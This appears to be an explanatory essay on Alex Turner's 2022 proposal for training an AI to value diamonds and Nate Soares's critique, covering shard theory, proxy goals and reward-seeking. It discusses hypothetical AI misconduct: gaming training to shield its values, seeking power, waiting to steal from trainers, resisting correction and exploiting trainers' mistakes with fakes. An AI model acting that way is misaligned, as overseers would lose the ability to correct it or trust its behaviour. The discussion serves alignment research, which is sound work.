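# Training an AI to value diamonds: Alex Turner's 2022 proposal and Nate Soares's reply

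## The diamond problem and the theory of shards

In October 2022 Alex Turner, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, published *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a story about training an imaginary AI. The training uses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which rewards make the actions that led to them more likely in future. By the end the AI is far more capable than people, has taken over the world, and makes an enormous amount of diamond because it learned to value diamond. Turner was writing about alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. If simple rewards could plausibly give an AI a chosen value that lasts, alignment might not need exotic techniques.

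Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied on 13 October. He expected such training to produce a jumble of values, only some of them about diamonds, and he saw no way to tell which would remain once the AI began to examine and revise itself. He also thought Turner had changed the question. The diamond problem that MIRI had posed years earlier required a good deal more.

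### The diamond maximizer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out the problem in *Diamond maximizer* (2015), a page on the online encyclopedia Arbital. The task is only to describe a program that would create about as much diamond as is physically possible, and the description may assume a computer of any finite size.

Yudkowsky picked diamond because physics supplies a definition. A carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with any number of neutrons, and it counts as diamond while it shares covalent bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms. The score of a whole history of the universe, h, is the total time that carbon atoms spend in that state:

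U(h) = Σ τ(c), summed over every carbon atom c in h,

where τ(c) is the time, measured along the atom's own path through spacetime, during which c has its four carbon neighbours. The page at first gave the number as three, until a reader asked whether it should be four. In graphite each carbon atom has three carbon neighbours, so a flawless maximizer of the first version might have filled the universe with pencil lead.

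The problem uses a simple goal because human values are complicated, and maximizing a simple proxy for them tends to produce outcomes nobody wanted. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) discusses Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a recognizer of happy faces and voices, then have a powerful AI maximize what it detects. The AI would score highest by manufacturing vast numbers of cheap animatronic faces. With diamond, there is no such gap between the measure and the goal, provided the definition is right. If the task is still out of reach, the difficulty cannot come entirely from the complexity of human values, and it cannot come from a shortage of computing power, which the problem assumes is unlimited.

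Yudkowsky judged that the task was still out of reach. The computer is a physical object, so the agent is part of the world it acts on. It has to foresee that damage to its hardware would end its work, build helper machines that keep to the goal, and keep the goal itself while rewriting its own code (reflective stability). It may also meet other agents that can predict its choices. Yudkowsky therefore offered a reduced version, in which the computer is outside the physics of its universe and no other agent is trying to outguess it. The remaining difficulty seems to be specifying which part of the agent's model of the world is diamond. Arbital calls this the ontology identification problem, an ontology being the list of basic things that a model of the world contains.

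Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented that the example was good to have at hand, but he doubted it was much easier than the problem people really care about.

### An agent that knows only atoms

AIXI is the standard mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every computer program that could predict its observations and rewards from its actions, gives more weight to the programs that have predicted best, and chooses its actions using their predictions. One of those programs may well contain an atom-by-atom model of the Earth. But AIXI treats the programs as black boxes, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds inside one. We know the meaning of only the output, such as the predicted feed from a webcam. An agent that maximized images of diamonds in that feed would have pictures of diamonds placed in front of the webcam.

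A natural repair is to fix the format of the hypotheses in advance. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works this through with an agent named AIXI-atomic, which considers only universes of classical atoms, physics as it stood around 1900. Each atom is a token with a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. Counting diamond now takes a few lines of code: count the type-6 tokens whose list holds exactly four type-6 tokens. The agent updates its probabilities on what the webcam shows and scores each action a by the diamond it can expect:

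E(a) = Σ P(w) · D(w, a)

Here w ranges over atomic universes, P(w) is the probability of w given the evidence so far, and D(w, a) is the amount of diamond in w if the agent takes action a. The agent takes the action with the highest score. The example also assumes a known rule for translating any simulated universe into webcam data, so that no other problem arises first.

In our universe, atoms have nuclei, nuclei have parts, and all of them obey quantum mechanics. When AIXI-atomic runs experiments, the results don't fit a plain world of classical atoms. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that carbon atoms had always had six-proton nuclei, and would keep pursuing diamonds. AIXI-atomic can't do this because it has no hypothesis in which nuclei exist as such. Its simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is a universe of classical atoms containing a gigantic computer, also made of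 classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe around that imaginary computer. It is not obvious what this would mean for the diamonds around us.

Adding quantum universes to the list does not help if the counting rule stays the same. The rule finds no type-6 tokens in them, so D takes the same value there whatever the agent does. Those universes therefore add the same amount to every action's score and don't affect which action the agent chooses. An agent 99.99 percent sure that it lives in a quantum world would base every choice on the 0.01 percent chance that it doesn't. Soares describes the same failure in a system that learns its goal from labelled examples and later moves from an atomic to a nuclear model of physics. He credits the problem to a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc.

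Solving the problem requires a rule for carrying a goal over from an old picture of the world to a new one, and Arbital had no candidate. Such a rule is hard to find partly because it involves value judgments. An agent that has just learned about neutrons finds that carbon-14 bonds exactly as ordinary carbon does but weighs slightly more, and its old concept of carbon doesn't determine whether carbon-14 counts. The counting rule would break just as thoroughly if the same agent developed a more efficient way of representing diamonds, which would probably happen much sooner than a discovery of new physics.

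One commenter on the Arbital article thought the problem was an artifact of the toy example, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently arrived at the same objection. The commenter argued that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it, which everyone agrees won't work in practice. A system that learned the concept from experience could use the same learning to revise it when its understanding of physics changed. The commenter added that MIRI researchers, when pressed, fell back on a subtler justification for the problem that nobody had published.

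This criticism of AIXI-atomic seems right. Nobody now expects to build a capable AI around a hand-written list of atoms, and Turner's story begins with a network that has already learned what diamonds are. But the network's decisions may not depend on that concept, because an AI can know what a diamond is without valuing it.

### Shards

Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, is his account of how a concept comes to govern decisions. It began as a theory of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary that CHAI published, defines a shard as an influence on decisions that past reinforcement has formed and that particular contexts activate. Suppose a friend smiles at you and your brain's reward circuitry responds. The thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to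 tell a joke, gain more influence over future decisions. After enough such events, you have something like a friendship shard. It is most active in the friend's company because it formed mostly there. Turner takes the theory to predict the familiar fact that people care more about those they can see.

Shards act through the agent's world model, the concepts and predictive machinery it uses to represent its surroundings. In Turner's picture, a capable agent forms a rough plan, its world model predicts what would follow, and the active shards "bid" for or against the plan based on that prediction. A diamond shard bids for plans whose predicted outcomes contain diamonds, as the world model represents them. It can therefore favour a plan that never earned reward in training, which is how the AI in the story comes to take over server farms.

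In Turner's proposal, the agent steers towards typical diamonds without using a definition of diamond, just as a person can want a diamond without having decided whether one made of carbon-14 would count.

The theory also includes a claim about reward, which Turner had defended in an essay that July. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computation in the network brought it about, so a system trained by reinforcement need not end up wanting reward, though many people expect it to. For example, a robot rewarded for putting trash in a bin is processing trash and bins when the reward arrives, so its trash-related habits grow stronger. Later it may work out that a button triggers the reward. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons and eventually to stop clearing trash, which is bad by the values it already has, so it leaves the button alone. Turner cites evolution as a precedent,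 since it selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

Turner still expected some weaker attachment to reward, and he has since conceded more. In a 2025 note, he wrote that he had not understood in 2022 how pretraining on text would let a network think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, which could then strengthen those thoughts. The AI in the diamond story also starts from a large pretrained network, so the concession applies to it.

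### Which problem is worth solving

Turner, like MIRI, chose diamonds because they allow a test of whether trainers can give an AI a particular goal without first agreeing on what humanity wants. He dropped the requirement that the AI make as many diamonds as possible. His AI should make a great many, but it may also care about power, games or human approval. MIRI had asked for a formula, while Turner wanted a training process that engineers could imagine running, in this case a series of tasks with a diamond at the end of each. His story counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone, because it is meant to test whether trainers can choose what an AI values, not to be carried out.

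Soares thought this replaced the original problem with a different one. In his view, an AI that makes a little diamond does not meet MIRI's challenge, and neither does one that makes a decent amount while spending much of its resources on other things, though he allowed that the latter would be more progress. The challenge was to build something that definitely optimizes for one simple thing. He thought that anyone who could do that, even in an unrealistic model with unlimited computation, would have learned how to direct cognition toward targets in general. He summarized Turner's proposal as training the AI around diamonds and hoping that some care for diamonds survives as the AI becomes highly intelligent. He doubted that this would work, and thought that even a partial success would teach almost none of what the original problem was meant to teach.

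Turner replied that he had never claimed to solve MIRI's problem, and his post did include that disclaimer. He thought the problem was badly chosen. In his view, an agent that settles, on reflection, into optimizing a single quantity is "anti-natural" and extremely hard to get. He also considered it a poor model for the eventual aim, which he described as an AI that, among other goals, really helps people.

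Turner also objected to the assumption of unlimited computing power. With it, the obvious design is one that scores every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest score, but the search will find any mistake in the scoring. Turner regarded that design as basically impossible to align, so he thought studying it would teach lessons about a machine nobody should build. AIXI-atomic lends him some support, since its failure came from a design with no counterpart in deep learning. But the problem it illustrates, ontology identification, can also arise in a trained network without unlimited computing power. In his own list of open questions, Turner asks whether an AI's value of being near diamonds would still activate properly if the AI first took itself for a robot and then discovered that it was running across a server farm.

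Turner's last answer was that a training recipe can be useful knowledge even if it doesn't explain how the trained network will work. Using deep learning to solve computer vision was good advice years before anyone could explain how such networks recognize a cat, and a recipe that plausibly yields real diamonds would be progress in the same sense. I think the comparison supports the value of the recipe but addresses Soares's worry less well, because engineers could check a vision network on new photographs before relying on it, while the decisive test of the diamond AI comes when it can already change itself and resist correction.

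In January 2023, Soares clarified his view, without arguing for it, in a post that MIRI republished as *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable…”* (2023). He believes that the first minds people build will be tangles of kludges with no separate goal, and that what they end up doing will depend on how they resolve their internal tensions. He thinks an AI that goes all the way to superintelligence will probably end up with something like a single goal, but by then it will not let anyone change it. Some readers had thought he believed nearly the opposite, that any practical AI will have a tidy "goal slot" and the hard part is getting the right goal into it. The diamond maximizer was one attempt to draw researchers towards the missing skill of building a mind cleanly around a stable goal. People kept responding with training regimes that might, for all they knew,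 make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. This explanation comes close to the subtler justification that the commenter on Arbital had asked for.

The discussion under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post gives a small example of this ironing out. An AI that makes water learns that the hydrogen in water can be ordinary hydrogen or deuterium. It might switch entirely to heavy water, or put 90 percent of its resources into heavy water and 10 percent into ordinary water, for complicated reasons involving how it reflects and how its goals work.

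Pope doubted that the skill Soares wants exists. Asked on the podcast AXRP in 2023 about methods for aligning an AI to whatever goal someone happens to have, he said he leaned towards thinking there is no such process. He thinks goals, as far as they exist at all, are products of learning, and he would rather reproduce the process that gives humans their values. If he is right, MIRI's problem may have no solution. His doubt is also a difficulty for Turner, because diamonds are about as arbitrary a goal as anyone could choose.

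Soares and Turner agree on more of the facts than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both expect training to produce a mixture of context-bound drives rather than a clean goal. Turner thinks a mixture with a strong enough diamond shard will keep making diamonds, in which case a goal slot is unnecessary. Soares thinks a drive's current strength is a poor predictor of its place in the mind that emerges later. If he is right, Turner's recipe fails by Turner's own relaxed standard as well as by MIRI's.

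## How the training is meant to create a diamond value

Turner's case depends on the agent having a strong diamond shard by the time it can change itself, so much of *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes how training would build one. The post is written as a training story, a format devised by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. In a training story, the writer states what kind of AI the training should produce and then gives reasons to expect that result.

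### Pretraining, imitation and reward

Training starts with self-supervised learning, in which a large network learns to predict some parts of its data from other parts. The data come in several forms, such as text and images, and include more about diamonds than usual. This stage gives the network its world model, and Turner needs that model to contain a concept of diamond much like ours. He relies on the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world leads very different learners to the same concepts. One commenter thought he vastly overestimated how natural the concept of diamond is.

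Engineers next give the network a recurrent state, which carries information from one moment to the next, and an output that controls a body. The network learns to act by imitating recordings of people in a simulation, and the engineers then transfer the skill to a physical robot. Some of the recordings show people heading for diamonds because they want them. Turner thinks this makes the diamond concept more likely to form, since the people's concept of diamond explains where they go. Through imitation, the agent also sometimes walks up to diamonds before anyone has rewarded it. Policy gradient training needs this because it can only strengthen behaviour the agent already shows sometimes.

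Reward starts only at this point. The agent receives it for going near diamonds, and policy gradient updates, computed over batches of experience, make the actions that led there more likely. Self-supervised learning continues during this stage, so the world model keeps improving. The agent has one continuous history and carries its memories from task to task, whereas many reinforcement learning experiments reset the environment after each attempt.

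Turner therefore expects reward to build on what the network learned in pretraining. Research on language models offers some support: in *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining. But this finding is about behaviours rather than values, and an agent can walk towards a diamond for reasons other than valuing diamonds.

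### The contrast scenes

An agent rewarded for approaching a diamond might learn to approach diamonds, gems, shiny things or objects in general. Turner expects the resulting update to favour rules that are simple functions of concepts the network already uses, such as "if diamond seen, then move towards it". He points to the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how small changes to a network's weights change its behaviour, which suggests that a network learns fastest when what it is learning is similar to what it has already learned.

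The rule "if shiny, approach" is just as simple, though, so the trainers vary the scene. They reward the agent for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs, a shiny white non-diamond, or a small non-diamond. They give no reward for an empty scene. Turner imagined people watching the agent in 50 to 1,000 such trials.

A toy calculation, which is an illustration and not Turner's own, shows what the penalties do. Suppose the agent notices only three features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and approaches with probability

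P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a·diamond + b·shiny + c·object.

The weights a, b and c start at zero, so at first the agent approaches any object half the time. Each time it approaches, it gets a reward of +1 or −1, and training adds 0.25 times the reward to the weight of every feature present. A diamond has all three features, a sapphire and the white shiny object have the last two, and a chair has only the object feature.

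Two diamond scenes raise all three weights to +0.5. The agent now likes diamonds, but it also likes everything that shares a feature with them. Training then adds three penalized scenes, one with the sapphire, one with the white shiny object and one with the chairs. The weight on shiny falls by 0.25 twice, to 0, and the weight on object falls by 0.25 three times, to −0.25. The weight on diamond stays at +0.5, because no penalized scene contained a diamond.

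| Object in the scene | Chance of approach after two diamond scenes | Chance after the three penalized scenes as well |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 82% | 56% |
| Sapphire or white shiny object | 73% | 44% |
| Five chairs | 62% | 44% |

The preference is weak after five scenes but grows with repetition. After ten rounds of the same five scenes, the agent would go to diamonds about 92 percent of the time. Turner needs the agent to have a diamond concept before the rewards start, because without one a diamond and a sapphire would look identical to it, and no number of rounds would teach it to tell them apart.

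The calculation is much simpler than real training, in which the usual policy gradient rule takes smaller steps as the rewarded action becomes more certain, and the network has a vast number of overlapping features. Any feature present exactly when the diamond is present would gain the same weight as the diamond feature. Turner suggests looking inside the network to see which features a diamond activates, then adjusting the scenes until only the diamond feature sorts them correctly. He also passes on a suggestion from Charles Foster, who gave feedback on the post, to put a label reading "diamond" under the stone so that the network represents the diamond more strongly. The trainers would presumably have to move the label around as well, or the agent might learn to approach labels.

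### Why the agent cannot game the scenes

An agent that understood its training could defeat this process. For example, it might care about shiny objects but approach only diamonds, because it had worked out what the trainers wanted and didn't want the updates to change its real values. Turner argues that the scenes come too early for this. The agent has spent little time in continuous training, hasn't learned to link its thoughts across many moments, and doesn't know that it is in training. It can only respond to each scene by something like reflex, so an update changes its actual tendency to approach things, which is why Turner calls such updates "honest".

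This step looks weaker given Turner's later concession about pretrained networks. He also allows elsewhere in the story that the agent may have learned planning routines from pretraining and imitation, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that only has reflexes. Still, the agent would need to do more than know what reward is to game the scenes. Within the first few hundred trials, it would also have to recognize its own situation, foresee how an update would change it, and have some value worth protecting.

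If the training scenes work, the agent doesn't need an exact definition of diamond. The more strongly its world model registers a nearby diamond, the more strongly the shard pushes the agent to approach it. Unlike AIXI-atomic's counting rule, a learned concept can activate to different degrees, most strongly for typical diamonds.

A commenter noticed that the story hardly mentions the physical properties of diamond, and asked whether one could replace "approach diamond" with "satisfy humans" and keep the rest. The commenter suggested that this might be Turner's hidden agenda. Turner replied with a smirking emoji, but added that he did not expect the human version to go well as written. He said people would want such an AI to have a range of values, and "satisfy humans" would probably be bad as its only value concerning people.

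### Mazes, chess and a diamond at the end

At this stage, the agent is a robot that walks up to diamonds. Soares objected in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) that training only about diamonds would never teach it to think. He argued that training that required thought would reward thinking, and so would promote goals about understanding the world or using memory well.

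Turner replied that his curriculum already required thought. It starts with walking to a diamond, moves on to simulated chess, and then to increasingly hard mazes in the real world. The general method is to choose any task with a clear end and plenty of room for skill, let the agent play against itself where that makes sense, and put a diamond at the end. He agreed that other shards would also form during training.

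Turner also argued that such an agent could surpass the people it copied. Simple linear formulas often predict better than human experts when they use the factors the experts picked out, apparently because experts are good at spotting what matters but bad at weighing it. Imitation might likewise give the agent good routines for perceiving and acting, which reinforcement could then combine better than people do. This is a reason to expect some improvement over the human demonstrators, but an AI that could take over the world would have to improve on them far more.

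One reader could not see why an agent solving mazes would stay interested in diamonds. Turner's explanation is roughly that the agent tries something new, gets through a maze, sees the diamond and receives its reward. It probably expected a diamond from the start, so thoughts about diamonds were guiding it through the maze, and the update strengthens them along with whatever maze-solving skill it used. The next task may be chess, which does little for the maze skill but strengthens the diamond shard again. Since every rewarded task includes a diamond, that shard should gain the most overall and become active in most situations. This explanation depends on the agent thinking about the diamond while it works. If it solves mazes out of habit and the diamond comes as a surprise, much of the update strengthens the habit instead.

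Language models provide some evidence that dispositions learned in training can extend to new settings. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage beneficial traits. Results improved on dozens of benchmarks, including ones outside the training domains, and the gains held up under adversarial pressure. This fits Turner's expectation of broad activation, but benchmarks measure a model's behaviour and can't show which concept produced it.

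Turner also wants an agent that keeps pursuing diamonds after it has a few. Parts of the shard that pursue diamonds more aggressively should reach them more often and so grow stronger. To strengthen this tendency further, the trainers offer the agent lotteries. They reward it for choosing a 50 percent chance of five diamonds, which is worth 2.5 on average, and penalize it for taking two for certain instead.

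A second illustration, again not Turner's, shows how much one such lottery can do. Suppose the agent values n diamonds at n^k, where a smaller k means that extra diamonds matter less to it. It prefers the gamble when

½ · 5^k > 2^k,

which requires k to be above about 0.76. An agent with k = ½ prefers the two sure diamonds, so the training pushes against its caution. An agent with k = 0.8 already takes the gamble, and this lottery gives it no reason to value additional diamonds any more than it does. The trainers would need gambles closer to even to change that. Turner claims only that the lotteries make the agent more like a diamond maximizer in situations it represents in a similar way.

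### Keeping the concept as the agent learns

As its world model improves, the agent will develop concepts that no human has. One of them might predict reward better than "diamond" does and come to guide the agent's decisions instead. Turner thinks the diamond concept has "job security" because the agent already gets its rewards by using it. Each reward strengthens that concept further, leaving little pressure for an alien one to replace it.

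A commenter who liked the post was not sure that training works this way, and suggested that alien but effective concepts might keep advancing until the agent understood its own values well enough to want to stop them. Another commenter doubted that the order of learning matters so much in very large networks, where each small update may strengthen every part of the network that would have helped, instead of building up whichever shard formed first. The same commenter granted that more training data might restore the effect, and thought this was the most important thing to find out about such plans. Turner stressed in reply that the agent learns only from what it tries, so its current habits determine which rewards it encounters.

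Geodesic's later *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* gives that reply some support. It examines how a network's starting point affects the result of reinforcement learning, and illustrates "rich-get-richer dynamics". Such dynamics would help whichever shard starts ahead, even if it is a glitter shard rather than a diamond shard.

The plan therefore depends on good choices early in the curriculum, and Turner gives few rules for making them. *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023) raises this problem for the wider plan of teaching an AI human values by the same method. If the tasks are too easy, the agent can succeed without learning the concepts its trainers care about. If they get hard too quickly, it may learn something that is better than nothing but still wrong. For example, someone who learned chess only by playing a very strong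 program, with a reward for each captured piece, would learn to trade pieces rather than to win.

Turner answered that the range of good curricula may not be narrow. Value formation might be so robust that the obvious choices work, even if nobody knows it. Soares asked how anyone would find out. That seems the more useful question for someone deciding whether to run the training, and Turner agreed that high confidence would require more information.

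### The other shards

By the end of the story Turner pictures the following mixture.

| Shard | When it is mainly active |
|---|---|
| Acquiring diamonds | Most situations; the strongest part of the diamond shard |
| Being near diamonds | When the agent can easily bring diamonds close |
| Seeing diamonds | When diamonds are nearby |
| Producing diamonds | When materials and technology are at hand |
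| Seeking power | Most situations, especially when the agent can gain options or improve its chance of survival |
| Reward | Where reward used to be easy to get |
| Playing and winning games | When a video game is nearby or under way |
| Human approval | Near people, in settings like those of early training; weak |

The power shard forms because gaining options and resources helps with many tasks. At first the agent seeks power to get diamonds, but after enough reinforcement it also wants power for its own sake. The approval shard stays weak because human approval is not the main cause of most rewards, so the agent seldom thinks about it when rewarded.

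Turner expects the reward shard to be fairly weak too, since thoughts about diamonds have a head start. The toy model in the later *Physics of RL* makes this less certain. In that model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety lets it dominate even when it starts out very improbable. Turner's curriculum is varied by design. Every task includes a diamond, which gives diamond-seeking the same kind of advantage, but when holding two diamonds would bring a penalty, the lotteries favour an agent that thinks about reward.

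*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model is motivated by reward. A model that seeks reward should change its behavior when it comes to believe that its grader rewards something else. But if researchers convince a model that its grader prefers one style of code, and it adopts that style, it may only have concluded that the user prefers it too. The researchers therefore train the model on synthetic documents that give it contrasting beliefs, which separates pleasing the grader from serving the user. The method isn't limited to reward-seeking, so a similar test might help distinguish a wish for diamonds from a wish for reward.

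By the time the agent could steal diamonds from its trainers, it understands that trying would be unwise, and it waits.

### What Turner left open

Turner closes the story with five questions, which he calls non-exhaustive:

1. Is shard theory broadly the right picture?
2. How can trainers ensure that the diamond concept forms?
3. How can they ensure that the diamond shard forms?
4. How can they ensure that this shard generalizes and connects with the agent's model of itself, so that other shards don't remove it?
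5. How can they avoid a catastrophic change in the agent's concepts when it suddenly becomes better at reflection?

Turner thinks human beings, the only general intelligences known when he wrote, are evidence for shard theory, but he notes that an AI may learn differently. The concept and the shard form early, when researchers can still look inside the network and run experiments on weaker systems. He thinks the results will carry over to stronger ones because networks with different designs tend to learn the same examples in a similar order, and stronger networks then go on to learn more. That finding comes mostly from image classification, so it may not apply to how values form.

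The hope of looking inside the AI has held up fairly well. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that training a language model on a narrow subject strongly biases its internal activity, and that simple tools can recover the subject from those biases. Trainers might use such tools to see that their robot had become preoccupied with diamonds, but it would be harder to tell whether the robot wanted diamonds, or wanted them more than reward.

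Turner thinks the fourth question needs a better theory of how values form, and the fifth mostly needs more thought. He thinks all five are easier than the problems alignment researchers usually work on, such as writing a grading rule that a superintelligence can't exploit.

Turner warned that he had invented many of the details and that plenty of them would be wrong. He was defending a template, and said he would be surprised if it was both unworkable and about as hard to fix as other approaches to alignment. When readers complained that policy gradients need enormous amounts of experience, he agreed that another method might reach superintelligence sooner on the same budget, but said he had not tried to make the story efficient.

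Turner thought general AI was more likely to come from language models reasoning in words than from a robot like the one in his story. He used reinforcement learning because he was more comfortable thinking about it. Language models are now trained with reinforcement learning too, and Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, attribute the models' recent advances in reasoning largely to it. Turner's sequence of broad pretraining followed by reward is therefore closer to current practice than his disclaimer suggests, although the rewards now tend to come from mathematics and code.

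## Whether the agent would learn to value diamonds or something else

In Turner's proposal, trainers reward the agent when it reaches a diamond, but the agent could come to value other things present at that moment, such as glittering objects, finishing a task that took thought, or the reward itself.

### Thinking, glitter and nearness

Soares had warned that training that requires thinking would also reward goals such as understanding the world. Turner accepts this because he only needs the diamond shard to be strong, even if the agent has other values too.

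A commenter tested Soares's worry against human evolution. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants and also gave them curiosity and many other quirks, yet they still have children. Another reader replied that people have fewer children as they become richer and better educated. Contraception, pets and consumer spending now satisfy drives that once led to babies, and a birth rate below replacement eventually leads to no descendants at all. One response was that MIRI predicts something much more extreme, that an AI trained to care about people would almost certainly not care about them at all. Contraception is still an awkward example for Turner, because people could satisfy the drive without having children only when technology allowed it, and his AI ends up with far more technology than it had in training.

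Soares also expected any diamond-like goal to come with other goals, about glittering things, stones cut in stylized ways, and "proximity to diamond rather than presence of diamond". Turner asked why Soares wrote "rather than" instead of "in addition to". Turner agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly and called this one of the main ways the story could fail, but he thought fairly simple changes to the training would plausibly fix it.

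Nearness looks like the most serious of these proxies, because the trainers directly reward approaching diamonds. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who thought most of the story was right, said that arguably nothing in the curriculum rewards the agent for causing more diamond to exist. The agent might never think of making any, and could even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. He suggested rewarding the total amount of diamond instead. Turner was willing to add such rewards but expected the acquisitive agent to make diamonds anyway. He compared this to his own liking for the idea of Dyson swarms, fleets of solar collectors around a star, which he has never been rewarded for building.

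Soares described much of his case as a generalization of another of his essays, *Niceness is unnatural*. In it, he argues against the hope that a mind trained among other agents, and rewarded for playing well with them, will turn out kind. Our ancestors could have gained the same benefits from many strategies that weren't kind, and the form kindness took in people depended heavily on the details of their environment. Likewise, an agent could collect a diamond reward in many ways without caring about diamonds.

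Turner thought "contingent" was a better word than "unnatural", since human development predictably produces niceness. But much of the problem remains, because anyone who wants a contingent result has to know what it depends on. The trainers have one advantage over evolution, because they can reward the thing they want and penalize its lookalikes, while evolution favoured kindness only for its effects.

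*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a video game experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. The agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Turner's contrast scenes are meant to prevent this by separating diamonds from the features that usually accompany them, but they can only separate features the trainers think of.

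A model can learn to follow a proxy that is often wrong. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint giving an answer supposedly suggested by another person. Only correct answers earned reward. In different runs, the hint was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. After 100 updates, they tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong hints. Hints had almost no effect on models whose training hints had been right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or on those trained without hints.

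The example question has four options, so a hint that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess. The models ignored such a hint but adopted one that was right half the time. Following the hint was presumably easier for such small models than doing the arithmetic. Turner's agent should have less trouble with its task, because it can already recognize a diamond when the rewards begin.

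The researchers describe the spread of such habits with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can read off a model's output, it takes the form

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the trait in an output, T is its average level across the model's outputs, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies an output's probability. If the trait is more common in the outputs that training favours, the covariance is positive and the trait spreads, even if it did nothing to earn the reward. Soviet foxes bred only for tameness acquired floppy ears in a similar way.

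Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 features inside a larger model during training on word problems. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally grew more active, and those that correlated negatively generally grew less active. The researchers suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, which is roughly what the sapphire does in Turner's scenes. To do this, trainers must already know which trait to penalize and be able to detect it.

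### Convincing fakes

Wentworth thought the story had a fatal flaw because it assumed that the trainers never reward the wrong thing. If they reward the agent for approaching a fake that fools them, a concept that covers both real diamonds and good fakes predicts reward better than "diamond" does. The agent may well have such a concept, since people use both in the same kinds of jewellery.

The toy calculation can include this case. Give the agent a fourth feature, "looks like a diamond", which real diamonds and convincing fakes share. Two rewarded diamond scenes raise the weights on "diamond" and "looks like a diamond" to +0.5 each. If the trainers then reward a fake, the weight on looks rises to +0.75 while the weight on diamond stays at +0.5. If they catch the fake and penalize the approach, the weight on looks falls to +0.25. In general, after n real diamonds, r rewarded fakes and p penalized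 fakes, all of which the agent approaches,

diamond = 0.25 · n

looks = 0.25 · (n + r − p).

If no fake diamonds appear, the two weights stay equal, and training gives the agent no reason to prefer real diamonds. After 100 diamonds and one rewarded fake, the weight on "diamond" is 25 and the other is 25.25, so a rare mistake makes little difference. For the weight on "diamond" to become the larger one, the trainers must catch some fakes, or the agent must earn rewards for diamonds it cannot see.

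Quintin Pope doubted that the agent would learn the process behind its rewards. He argued that people, even neuroscientists who know about their own reward circuits, do not usually end up pursuing activity in those circuits. Wentworth partly accepted this but replied that the agent needs to learn only some simple pattern in the trainers' mistakes. For example, in an early experiment on learning from human feedback, an AI learned to hold a gripper in front of a ball so that the gripper seemed to be grasping the ball.

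Pope then argued that training would produce many overlapping shards, each based on a slightly different concept of a diamond. The agent might prefer polished stones to giant slabs of pure diamond, because its trainers probably do, but the shard for appearance would not replace the diamond shard.

Turner thought a few mistakes would only weaken the diamond shard somewhat. He imagined trainers who reward 99 percent of approaches to cut gems but only 90 percent of approaches to uncut ones, or who are grumpy for the first five minutes and give fewer rewards. Wentworth answered that these mistakes withhold a reward the agent deserves, which is seldom dangerous, whereas a fake gets the agent a reward it doesn't deserve. Turner replied that many other rewards would come from video games and text adventures in which the agent collects diamonds, and that these would do little to strengthen a shard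 about fooling people's eyes. In the toy calculation, a rewarded text adventure raises only "diamond", so it cancels one rewarded fake.

Wentworth and Turner also disagreed about how quickly a shard gains weight. Wentworth expected the weight to grow exponentially with the number of cases the shard predicts better than its rivals. If each such case doubled its relative weight, ten rewarded fakes would make the shard for looks 1,024 times as heavy as the diamond shard. Turner had assumed closer to linear growth, and conceded that exponential growth would probably break his particular story even if the trainers made no mistakes. Wentworth later said his conclusion didn't depend on exponential growth, since long training on varied data could have the same result. The hint experiment is closer to Wentworth's picture, because the models followed either nearly all the wrong hints or hardly any,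 and the hints' influence showed no sign of rising in proportion to their accuracy.

Wentworth also asked why having many shards would help. If every shard is an imperfect proxy, some action can probably satisfy them all without producing what the trainers wanted, because conditions that make one proxy fail tend to make others fail too. For example, a convincing fake diamond glitters, has the right cut and can be close to the agent. Turner's intuition was that with more shards bargaining over the agent's decisions, some are more likely to match the trainers' interests.

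That intuition works best if the shards make independent mistakes. Five shards that each fail in 20 percent of cases would all fail in 0.03 percent of cases if their mistakes were independent, but in 20 percent if the mistakes always coincided. Shards that learned from the same trainers' rewards are likely to share many of the trainers' mistakes.

### Whether the first values last

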